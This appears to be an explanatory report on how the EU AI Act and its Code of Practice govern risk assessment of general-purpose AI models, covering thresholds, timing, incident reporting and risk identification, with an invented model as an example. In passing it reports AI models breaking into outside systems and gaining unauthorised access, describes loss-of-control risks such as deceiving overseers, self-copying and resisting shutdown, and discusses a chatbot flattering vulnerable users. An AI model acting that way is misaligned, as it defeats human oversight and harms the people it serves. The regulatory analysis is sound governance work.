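# Risk assessment of general-purpose AI models: procedures, release decisions and the reliability of predictions

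## Why general-purpose models are assessed by procedure

A general-purpose AI model, also called a foundation model, is one that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Each can draft letters, write software, tutor schoolchildren and summarise medical notes. Assessing the risk of such a model means working out what serious harm could result from it, how likely and how severe that harm is, and whether the company that made the model should release it. The company, which European law calls the provider, does most of this work itself. Regulators set out what the work must include and check the result.

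Both sides follow a procedure rather than a fixed list of dangerous uses. The provider repeats the steps of this procedure as the model and its circumstances change. The reasons are clearest in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which uses a list for finished AI products and a procedure for the most advanced models inside them.

### Sorting products by use

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants, and consists of a model and the other components it needs to run. The Act sorts systems into four tiers by use, and *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of each. The Act prohibits social scoring and systems that manipulate vulnerable people. It treats medical diagnostics, biometric identification, hiring and credit decisions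 as high-risk, so providers must run a risk management system, keep technical documentation, arrange for human oversight and pass a conformity assessment before selling such systems. For chatbots and deepfakes, it requires transparency so that people know they are dealing with AI. It places few or no requirements on spam filters and the AI in video games.

The tiers are still changing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It also prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Both prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the timetable in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*,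 by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Classifying AI systems by use works for a tool that ranks job applicants. Its provider knows the task, the likely users and the people a bad ranking could harm, and can describe the setting where the tool is safe to use. The provider of a general-purpose model knows none of this. One customer may use the model to build a spam filter and another to build a hiring tool, so the same model can fall into several risk tiers at once. The law would miss most of the danger if it classified the model by its mildest use, but classifying by the worst use would make every capable model high-risk or forbidden.

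Some dangers also belong to no product category. A model that is good at biology may be able to help design weapons, even though nobody markets a product for that purpose. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that such capabilities arise in training, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that no single application reveals them.

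Legal scholars raised a version of this objection in 2023, when the Act was still a draft. They argued that because the tiers were based on broad fields of application, regulators would misjudge the size of the risk and be too strict with some systems and too lenient with others. They thought the problem was worst for language models, because even the developers could not foresee how they would be used. They proposed rating specific scenarios instead, using a method from climate science that combines the source of harm, what is exposed to it, how vulnerable the exposed people are, and what safeguards already exist. They acknowledged that this would be harder to administer and might deter investors at first.

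The legislature kept the tiers for systems and wrote a separate chapter for models instead of adopting that scheme. The EU later reintroduced scenarios in guidance, where it tells providers to describe how each risk could lead to harm.

The two new prohibitions faced the same difficulty, because an image generator can produce forbidden pictures without being intended to. The European Union therefore banned the sale of systems intended to produce such material, and also of systems for which it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. An image generator's legality now depends on what users can foreseeably make it do and how well its filters work, which a provider can only find out by assessing it.

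### The separate rules for models

Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines in Article 3(65). Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, break the definition into three elements:

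- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, the line of companies that build on the model and on one another's products.

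Most of the difficulty comes from the word "specific". If it means that the whole category of risk exists only in the most advanced models, almost nothing qualifies, since older models also give some help to hackers and propagandists. A reading that only requires the capability to be present in the most advanced models would cover nearly everything, including ordinary factual errors in generated text. Hacker and colleagues would like a broad reading but conclude that the law supports a middle one, on which a risk is systemic if the most advanced models make it markedly greater than less advanced models do. For example, the risk of poisoning would count if an older model gave a would-be poisoner a little help with chemistry and a new one gave far more.

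A grave risk can therefore fall outside the Act's definition if old and new models pose it equally. Hacker and colleagues think this is a mistake, and they cite a good example, the "nudification" tools that did severe harm using image models well behind the frontier. They also note that when stronger models appear, a frontier model can drop out of the class even though nothing about it or its users has changed. They object more to the definition than to the duties. They accept that a legislature may reserve heavy obligations for a few models, to spare small firms or to concentrate enforcement, but they want the Act to state that choice openly instead of implying that only the most advanced models can do systemic harm.

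The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so belongs in the class, if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are elementary calculations such as additions and multiplications. A single chip performing 10<sup>15</sup> of them a second would need about 317 years to reach that threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

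A provider can calculate training compute before anyone has tested the model or thought of a use for it, but compute is a crude measure of danger. Hacker and colleagues worry that it misses smaller models embedded deep in critical infrastructure, and that more efficient training keeps weakening the link between compute and capability. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's guidance on systemic risk worry instead that the compute threshold will cover too many models. In a statement printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of that guidance, they wrote that they had drafted for about 5 to 15 providers, while estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, and look at thresholds based on capability.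 These criticisms can both be right. The threshold determines which providers must carry out an assessment, and the danger a model poses has to be judged in that assessment.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) lists four duties that Article 55 of the Act places on these providers: to evaluate the model, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to track and report serious incidents, and to keep the model secure against digital and physical intrusion. The article is short, and CSET remarks that the requirement to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" gives a provider little practical guidance.

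### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills that gap. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern all providers of general-purpose models, while its Safety and Security chapter concerns only providers of models with systemic risk.

The Code is voluntary, and it has less legal weight than many early accounts supposed. In July 2026, the European Union stated in recital 41 of the amending regulation that codes of practice have limited legal effect and grant no "presumption of conformity", under which regulators would take adherence to the Code as compliance with the law. CSET and Hacker and colleagues had both written that signatories enjoy this presumption. Only harmonised standards can grant it. These are technical standards whose references the EU publishes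 in its Official Journal, and Schwab and colleagues found that none yet exists for general-purpose models. According to the Code's own statement of objectives, reprinted in Zacherl (2025), *Code of Practice*, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

Signing the Code still benefits providers. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A provider that doesn't sign has the same duties under Article 55 but must show by other means that it meets them. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026.

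The Commission lists 21 signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also not on the list. Fewer than 21 companies carry out the safety procedure, because the Safety and Security chapter is optional for providers with no systemic-risk model, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

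### The sequence of steps

The Safety and Security chapter centres on a sequence of steps found in almost every scheme for managing severe AI risk, though the terms vary. The provider identifies the systemic risks that could stem from the model, including four that the Code specifies for every provider. It analyses each risk by gathering evidence and estimating probability and severity. It then decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it puts safeguards in place and starts again from identification.

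Parents who move with a two-year-old into a house with a garden pond go through the same steps. They notice that the child could drown (identification). They consider how often the back door is open and how quickly a small child drowns (analysis). They have already agreed that the child must never be able to reach water alone, so they decide that the pond is unacceptable as it is (decision on acceptance). They put up a fence (mitigation). Then they check the garden again, because visitors leave gates open, and once more the following summer, when the child has learned to climb.

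Without an agreed rule, parents who had just paid for the house might convince themselves that the pond was safe enough. They need a second look because the situation changes when they add a safeguard or when the child can do more than last year.

The procedures for assessing AI risk come from general risk management. The International Organization for Standardization has long published ISO 31000, a risk management standard for organisations of any kind, and Irigoyen and colleagues trace how later documents adapted it. ISO/IEC 23894 gives techniques to identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks particular to AI, in line with ISO 31000. The risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology groups the work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

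The AI Act requires a risk management process for high-risk systems too, but the provider of a general-purpose model must first identify what the risks are. With a hiring tool, the legislature has already decided that the use is risky, and the provider knows the tool's purpose, the kind of user and the operating environment. The law also leaves much of the judgement to providers of general-purpose models, who choose many of the scenarios and tests and write the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

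### How far the approach has spread

Two American states have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 covers foundation models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU threshold. It requires large developers to publish a framework, a standing document on how they assess and mitigate severe risks. The law defines developers' duties in terms of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". Schwab and colleagues note that these terms have no direct counterpart in EU law. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents.

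South Korea's Framework Act of 2025 and its implementing decree also set a compute threshold and impose risk management and assessment duties. These duties apply to "AI business operators", which include both developers and deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their own work. The Act refers to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, but names none of the catastrophic risks that dominate the European Code. A company could therefore follow much the same steps under the Korean and European rules while examining quite different harms.

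Schwab and colleagues made the widest comparison, mapping the rules of twenty jurisdictions as they stood at the end of July 2026. They left out the United States and China and chose places that host no frontier developer, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. Sixteen have at least one provision on assessing systemic risk, but only four have made any such provision binding law. Of those four, only the EU and Korea have a binding duty in force that applies to model providers across the whole economy. Brazil's binding rules cover the courts' own use of AI and the distribution of synthetic campaign material, and Australia's apply to suppliers of internet services. Kenya, Chile and Nigeria have drafted mandatory duties for providers but have not enacted them.

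The survey's figures on who must do the work need some care:

| | Risk assessment | Evaluation and verification |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictions with a provision | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Who bears the duty | public authorities 46 percent, providers nearly as many, deployers 3 provisions | deployers 43 provisions, providers 40, national authorities 30 |
| Binding duties that reach a model's developer | EU and Korea | EU and Korea |

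Testing duties fall on deployers slightly more often than on providers. These figures count provisions, however, and one article of a statute can matter more than a dozen guidelines. Schwab and colleagues warn that the counts measure the density of rules, not their strength. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, six are binding, and two of those apply to the company that built the model.

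The emphasis on deployers and public bodies is understandable, because these governments cannot license or tax developers abroad. But it limits what an assessment can achieve. A hospital can test how a diagnostic assistant behaves on its own wards, but it cannot inspect the training data or redo the safety training.

Companies may spread the procedure to more places than legislatures do. CSET argued that training is too expensive for providers to build a separate model for each market, so safety work done for Europe would benefit users elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues report the counter-argument that a provider can offer the same model everywhere but supply full documentation in Europe and the legal minimum elsewhere. Both claims can be true, which suggests that tests and safeguards will spread more easily than reports. Fewer than a quarter of the risk assessment provisions in the survey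 require anyone to share the result with a named authority. This hardly matters when the authority does the assessment itself, but a company that does the assessment can keep the findings internal.

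## When an assessment is due

A general-purpose model gains abilities during training and can gain more after release, for example when the provider lets it control a web browser. A single assessment on the day of release would miss both changes, so the Code of Practice spreads assessment over the model's life. The provider runs light, often automated tests at trigger points fixed in advance. It carries out the full assessment, with all four steps from identification to mitigation, before placing the model on the market, and repeats it when something important changes.

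### From the training plan to release

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as starting with the large pre-training run, in which the model acquires its general abilities from a huge body of data. The schedule for assessment therefore begins before there is a model to test. Anything the same provider later does to the model, before or after release, is part of the same life, so an updated version is not a new model.

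Providers plan large training runs well ahead, and the Commission expects them to estimate the training compute before they start. If the estimate passes the AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. The provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission doesn't accept planned safeguards as evidence that a model poses no such risk. Under the Code, which Zacherl reprints, the provider must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release.

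The framework has to name the trigger points and justify them. The Code suggests basing them on time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, how much computing power the model uses to answer, or which tools it can reach. It fixes no intervals. For a concrete set, a provider can turn to METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that tests AI models. It schedules light tests:

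- at each doubling of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for more efficient methods;
- after each phase of post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant;
- before new teams get access to the model;
- before the model gets new tools;
- before the model runs significant operations inside the company;
- when the model shows a new ability on a benchmark.

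METR left the justification blank for each company to write. Writing it is the hard part, because the company has to show that a dangerous ability is unlikely to appear and do harm between tests.

Light tests don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation. If a model's score on a set of automated hacking exercises jumps suddenly, the provider must widen its testing or go straight to a full assessment, though such a score can't establish that a model is safe. The Code also bars a provider that finds a model's risks unacceptable from continuing to develop or use it, so a bad result can stop a training run as well as a release.

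For a full assessment, the Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations, so a provider needs a nearly finished model about four weeks before release. It may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still holds. The provider must send the AI Office a Model Report by the day of release, with the results and the reasons for going ahead. A provider acting in good faith can send a shorter interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later.

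### What reopens a finished assessment

The provider must redo the full assessment and update the Model Report when it has good reason to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code gives examples:

- The model can do more or behaves differently, because of further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
- People use the model in materially different ways, or companies build it into different products.
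- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident, or in a near miss, which could have become a serious incident but did not.
- Researchers have developed much better tests, or have found that the earlier ones were a poor guide to the real world.

A provider may thus have to reopen its assessment because of an accident at a rival company, even though its own model is unchanged.

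If the provider deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the change. In all other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time", which the Code doesn't define. This is partly reasonable, since a provider can't schedule accidents as it can upgrades, but it means the vaguer deadline applies when problems emerge with a model already on sale.

The provider must also send the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. The provider must also review the framework itself at least every 12 months.

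### The exemption for similar models

A provider that releases a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model can save some of this work by comparing the new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. The reference model must either have reached the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have passed a full assessment whose report the AI Office has received. The provider must also know the reference model in detail and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

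The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if three conditions hold. First, the provider foresees no materially different way the harm could occur. Second, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question. Third, the provider knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially raise the risk.

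The provider still has to assess such a model before release, but it does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies on every risk, the provider does not have to make the six-monthly updates either. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or to do the work it skipped.

The cut-off date is a weak point, because a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if its provider never put it through the Code's procedure. There must also be no grounds for concern, but this requirement helps only if somebody has looked for such grounds.

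### Monitoring and incident deadlines

After release, the provider must track what the model does and how people use it. The Code suggests collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, searching known malware and public forums for signs of misuse, and analysing usage logs in ways that protect privacy. If the provider runs its own chatbot on the model, it must also monitor the model there. The provider must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to a matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. It can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

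Monitoring matters most for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the AI Act assumes a product's risks stay fairly stable once it is in use, and that occasional checks suit agents badly. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. The loss was trivial, but a test in Anthropic's offices would have been a poor guide to how the system behaved at the newspaper.

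If monitoring turns up a serious incident, the Code sets a deadline for the first report to the AI Office:

| Harm to which the model contributed | Days to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 5 |
| A person's death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 |

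The deadlines seem to depend on how fast the harm can spread, since a death is graver than most cyberattacks but can be reported later. A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough to require a report. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The deadlines run from the day the provider becomes aware of the model's involvement, not from the day of the harm. A provider that does little monitoring will learn of incidents late and can still meet the deadlines.

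It is also unclear how serious an incident must be before the AI Act requires a report. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers that incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report OpenAI filed. OpenAI filed no formal report on another case, the RubyGems incident, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company.

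### Models used only inside the company

Companies often use a model themselves long before they sell it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). The Code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market, so during this period of internal use the company may have only the results of light tests.

Some harm may happen before a model is released. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist. A model that writes its developer's code could sabotage that code, or weaken the safety research on which later models depend. METR therefore schedules some safeguards much earlier than release. The developer must have protection against theft ready before it develops a model with certain dangerous abilities. It must also have limits on what the model may do, and monitoring of the model's reasoning,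 in place before staff start using it.

Testing carries risks of its own, because testers give the model tools and may switch off its safeguards. No check at release could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test environment. According to OpenAI's technical report, cited in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model that the company used only internally.

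If a provider later releases a model, the Code covers the development that came before. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a model that the provider never releases. The argument against is that the Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. According to a Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), this is a structural gap that might let a dangerous model still in testing escape the rules.

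The case for requiring an assessment before internal use starts from recital 97 in the AI Act's explanatory preamble (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*). It exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But under the next sentence, models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accordingly excludes these models from the exemption. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat internal use as placing a model on the market if the process is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. On that view, a company that runs its customer service on an unreleased model would need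 a full assessment first. The guidelines aren't binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

Pistillo also argues that, in practice, a model needs tools and access to data to do useful work, so the company builds it into an AI system. The Act covers systems that a provider puts into service for its own use in the EU, and recital 97 treats a model inside such a system as placed on the market.

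The Act exempts models and systems made and used solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, by comparison with EU chemicals law, which treats small, controlled laboratory experiments more leniently than research to develop a product or scale up production. On this reading, a model confined to a closed experiment might be exempt, but one that helps build the company's next product would not be.

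This makes a good case that the Act covers a systemic-risk model once a company in the EU uses it internally for real work. The case is weaker for a model still in testing. Even Pistillo concludes that research and testing before internal use probably fall outside the Act, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing. California's law avoids part of the problem by expressly requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

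In October 2026 the Commission disclosed that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information on security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. The requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies.

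### One model from training to upgrade

The calendar below is for an invented model, Heron, whose provider follows the Code and tests at each doubling of training compute.

| Date | Event | Check or duty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The company estimates that training will take 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Notify the Commission by 18 January |
| 15 January | The company notifies the Commission | Approve the framework by 12 February |
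| 1 February | An 80-day pre-training run begins | Light tests at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, on 11 February, 21 February, 13 March and 22 April |
| 21 May | The first phase of post-training ends | Light test |
| 24 May | The company's programmers start using Heron | Light test before they get access |
| 11 June | The second phase of post-training ends | Light test |
| 14 June | The release version is ready | Full assessment, with evaluations until 9 July |
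| 26 July | Heron goes on the market | Model Report due; monitoring begins |
| 6 September | The company learns that intruders used Heron in a serious attack on a retailer's network | First incident report by 11 September; review whether the assessment still holds |
| 8 November | Developers connect Heron to a web browser for trials | Light test before they connect it |
| 13 December | The browser upgrade goes on sale | New full assessment and updated Model Report complete before this date |
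| 13 June 2028 | Six months have passed since the last report | Updated Model Report due, unless an exemption applies |

The deadline for the framework falls 11 days after training begins, so a careful company would approve the framework earlier. The programmers also work with Heron for three weeks before the full assessment starts. If their work is essential to a service that the company sells in the EU, the Commission's guidelines suggest that the full assessment was due by 24 May.

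The browser upgrade needs a full assessment even though nobody has retrained the model. Heron could previously only describe how to attack a website, but with a browser it might carry out the attack. The company can reuse its earlier results on biological weapons if it has good reason to think the browser doesn't affect them.

### Where the calendar fails

Heron's trigger points leave 40 days between the last two tests of the pre-training run. Any rule based on doublings leaves a long final gap, because the last doubling uses half of all the compute. If the company tested at each 25 percent increase in compute instead, the last gap would shrink to 16 days. It could also add a test every two weeks, regardless of compute.

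Frequent tests are of little use if nobody acts on the results. According to a claim published by Huxiu, OpenAI's team noticed unusual communications by the model during tests in May 2026 but let training continue, and the behaviour became part of the model. If that is right, more trigger points would not have helped. The company needed to agree beforehand which results would require stopping the run and who had the authority to stop it.

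Small updates can also add up to a large change without prompting a new assessment. Suppose that Heron scores 50 percent on a hacking test at release, and that its provider ignores any rise of less than 5 points. Each month's update adds 3 points, so none prompts a new assessment, but after six months Heron scores 68 percent. The provider can avoid this by comparing each update with the last version that was fully assessed, not with the previous month's version. This also fits the Commission's view that all the versions are one model.

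The exemption for similar models allows the same kind of drift. A provider may disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially raise the risk, and the Code doesn't clearly prevent it from using each exempted model as the reference for the next.

Changes by other companies can also add up. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Heron, that is about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A customer could stay far below this and still train Heron to be much better at one dangerous task. The customer would then normally have no duty to assess the modified model, and Heron's provider would have to discover the change through its own monitoring.

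## Identifying risks that are on no list

A full assessment starts with a list of risks, and the provider won't analyse or mitigate any risk missing from it.

Under the Code of Practice, four risks are always on the list. The provider must find any others through a structured search across five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

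### The four specified risks

The Code, in the text that Zacherl reprints, defines the four "specified systemic risks" roughly as follows:

- **CBRN:** the model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or contributes to an accident. It might make such weapons much easier to obtain or much more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, for example because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
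- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding security flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

A provider has to consider all four specified risks for every model, and can't drop one by arguing that it falls outside the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Under the Code, however, it can adjust the depth of its assessment to the level of risk.

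The definition of manipulation is narrow. It fits a state that uses a model to sway an election, but it fits less well when a chatbot leads many lonely users to rely on it and nobody planned this. That harm will probably get onto the list only if the provider's own search finds it.

### The search, step by step

The provider first lists candidate risks. It must draw on the Code's examples, which include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, harm to the environment, concentration of power, and sexual images of children or of people who did not consent. It must also consider general research, what it knows about this model and similar ones, past incidents and near misses, and any warnings from the AI Office or its scientific panel. The list should be long at this stage, because adding a candidate takes almost no effort.

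Under the Code, the provider then considers whether each candidate risk grows with the model's capabilities or reach, whether it can cause harm quickly, whether it can trigger other risks, whether the damage is hard to reverse, and whether a few people could cause disproportionate harm. The Code sets no weights or minimum score for these factors, so two careful providers could reach different conclusions from the same facts.

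The provider also looks for the sources of the risk. An appendix lists 14 capabilities, such as long-term planning and tool use; 10 propensities, such as making things up and colluding with other models; and 13 circumstances, such as the number of users, the amount of human oversight and how easily someone could remove the safeguards. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, called these lists "pretty state-of-the-art". They are useful because harm usually requires a combination of sources. For example, a model that can write malicious code is more dangerous if it can also run the code and nobody is monitoring it.

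Providers then filter the risks by three "essential characteristics" from the Act's definition of systemic risk: the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, significant for the EU market, and able to spread along the value chain. The Code also tells providers to extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research, so a risk that is small today can qualify if use of the model is growing quickly.

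The provider writes risk scenarios for each remaining risk and for the four specified ones, describing how the harm could happen. The Code asks only for an "appropriate" number and level of detail, which gives providers a lot of freedom, even though the scenarios shape the rest of the assessment. For example, when testers try to draw out the model's full ability, they must at least match the skill of the people who misuse it in the scenario. They learn very little from "A terrorist uses the model to make a weapon", but they can design a test if the scenario describes two biology graduates who have six months, a small budget and no laboratory experience.

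### A worked candidate: reliance on chat models

Suppose that 50 million people in the EU use chatbots built on Heron, the invented model from the calendar above. One candidate risk is that some users come to rely on Heron for company and advice, withdraw from other people or put off treatment, and become seriously ill. Heron's provider has to consider this risk because public mental health is among the Code's examples.

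The risk clearly grows with the number of users. If one in 10,000 of 50 million users became seriously ill, that would be 5,000 people. Some of the damage would be permanent. But the harm builds up slowly, doesn't obviously set off other risks, and isn't something a small group could inflict on everyone else.

Several sources could contribute to this risk. Heron can persuade and may be able to speak in a warm voice. It may also tend to flatter users and agree with them when they are wrong. The Code's list of propensities doesn't include flattery, but the list is open-ended and includes misalignment with human values. Relevant circumstances include how many users Heron has, how isolated they already are, and whether they treat it as a therapist.

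Two of the three essential characteristics are fairly easy to establish. Thousands of serious illnesses would be a significant effect on public health, which the Act counts as an impact on the market. The harm could also spread along the value chain, because every tutoring service or companion app built on Heron may inherit its tendency to flatter people.

It is much harder to say whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. On the strict reading, which admits only new kinds of risk, the provider can remove the risk from the list because people already confided in ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s. On the broad reading, it stays on the list because Heron can hold long, intimate conversations.

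Hacker and colleagues think the law supports the middle reading, under which the provider would need evidence that Heron is markedly worse than older models. The provider could, for example, randomly assign volunteers to Heron or to an older model for three months and compare their symptoms and how much time they spend with other people.

Even a good trial would leave two problems. First, total harm might rise only because Heron is cheaper and more people use it, and the Act's definition treats reach separately from capability. Second, Heron might do more harm because its provider trained it on users' approval and so taught it to flatter. A weaker model with the same training might be just as harmful, and a more capable one might be better at detecting that a user is in distress. The Code treats propensities as sources of systemic risk, but the legal test concerns capabilities.

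The choice of reading affects many other candidates too:

| Candidate | Strict reading | Middle reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness from reliance on chatbots | Exclude | Depends on a comparison with older models | Include |
| Intimate images made without consent | Exclude | Exclude if older image tools do as much harm | Include |
| Discriminatory answers | Exclude | Exclude unless advanced models discriminate markedly more | Include |
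| A major accident at a power station that a model runs unaided | Include if no older model could do the job | Include | Include |

The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code leaned towards a narrow view. In their statement criticising the compute threshold, which Zacherl also reprints, they urged the Commission to say that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". That phrase fits both the strict and the middle reading.

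The strict reading is hard to reconcile with the Code's examples. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and false content existed long before today's models, so there would be little point in telling providers to consider them if they could never qualify. The Code can't widen the Act's definition, which is a reason to reject the broad reading as well. The middle reading gives the examples a purpose, because the provider has to assess whether its model makes each problem markedly worse.

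Until someone runs the trial, Heron's provider should keep the risk on its list. The Code's recitals stress precaution where the data don't yet allow a complete assessment. A provider that dropped the risk for lack of evidence would also have no reason to pay for a study.

It could then write a scenario in which a 17-year-old with depression talks to Heron for hours every night through a companion app that remembers earlier conversations. He says that therapy is useless, Heron increasingly agrees, and he stops going. The same thing happens to thousands of other users, but the app's maker sees only that they keep using the app. Testers can use this scenario to check whether Heron becomes more agreeable over long conversations, whether stored memories make this worse, and whether the provider would notice.

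If the provider drops the risk instead, it may still have to report resulting harm to the AI Office, because serious harm to a person's mental health is a reportable incident under the Code. It would then have to take that incident into account in its next search for risks.

### How each search method fails

Most searches begin with a taxonomy, a classified list of known kinds of harm or their sources. A taxonomy makes people consider dull or unfashionable risks that they would otherwise skip. But it contains only what its compilers thought of, and it handles combinations badly. A team that ticks off "persuasion", "voice" and "many users" separately may never ask what happens when one model combines all three.

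Threat modelling deals with combinations better, because the analyst traces a chain of events from a model to a harm. The Code calls this "risk modelling", since "threat modelling" has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity. Analysts can start from a capability and ask what someone might do with it, or start from a disaster and work backwards. Meta works backwards, according to a comparison of companies' frameworks by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety. Meta defines catastrophic outcomes, maps what could cause them, and keeps the scenarios that are plausible, catastrophic, new and irreparable. This method suits a biological attack, but it would probably never pick up harm from reliance on chatbots, because that harm has no attacker and no single catastrophe.

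Expert panels can supply knowledge that the provider's staff lack, but their findings depend on which experts are chosen. Virologists and security researchers will mostly identify risks involving pathogens and hacking. Experts may also leave a risk out because the science is immature. The Future of Life Institute reports that in 2025 Anthropic consulted experts on highly persuasive models and concluded that the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments. Even if that was an accurate summary of the research, poor understanding of a risk is weak evidence that the risk is small.

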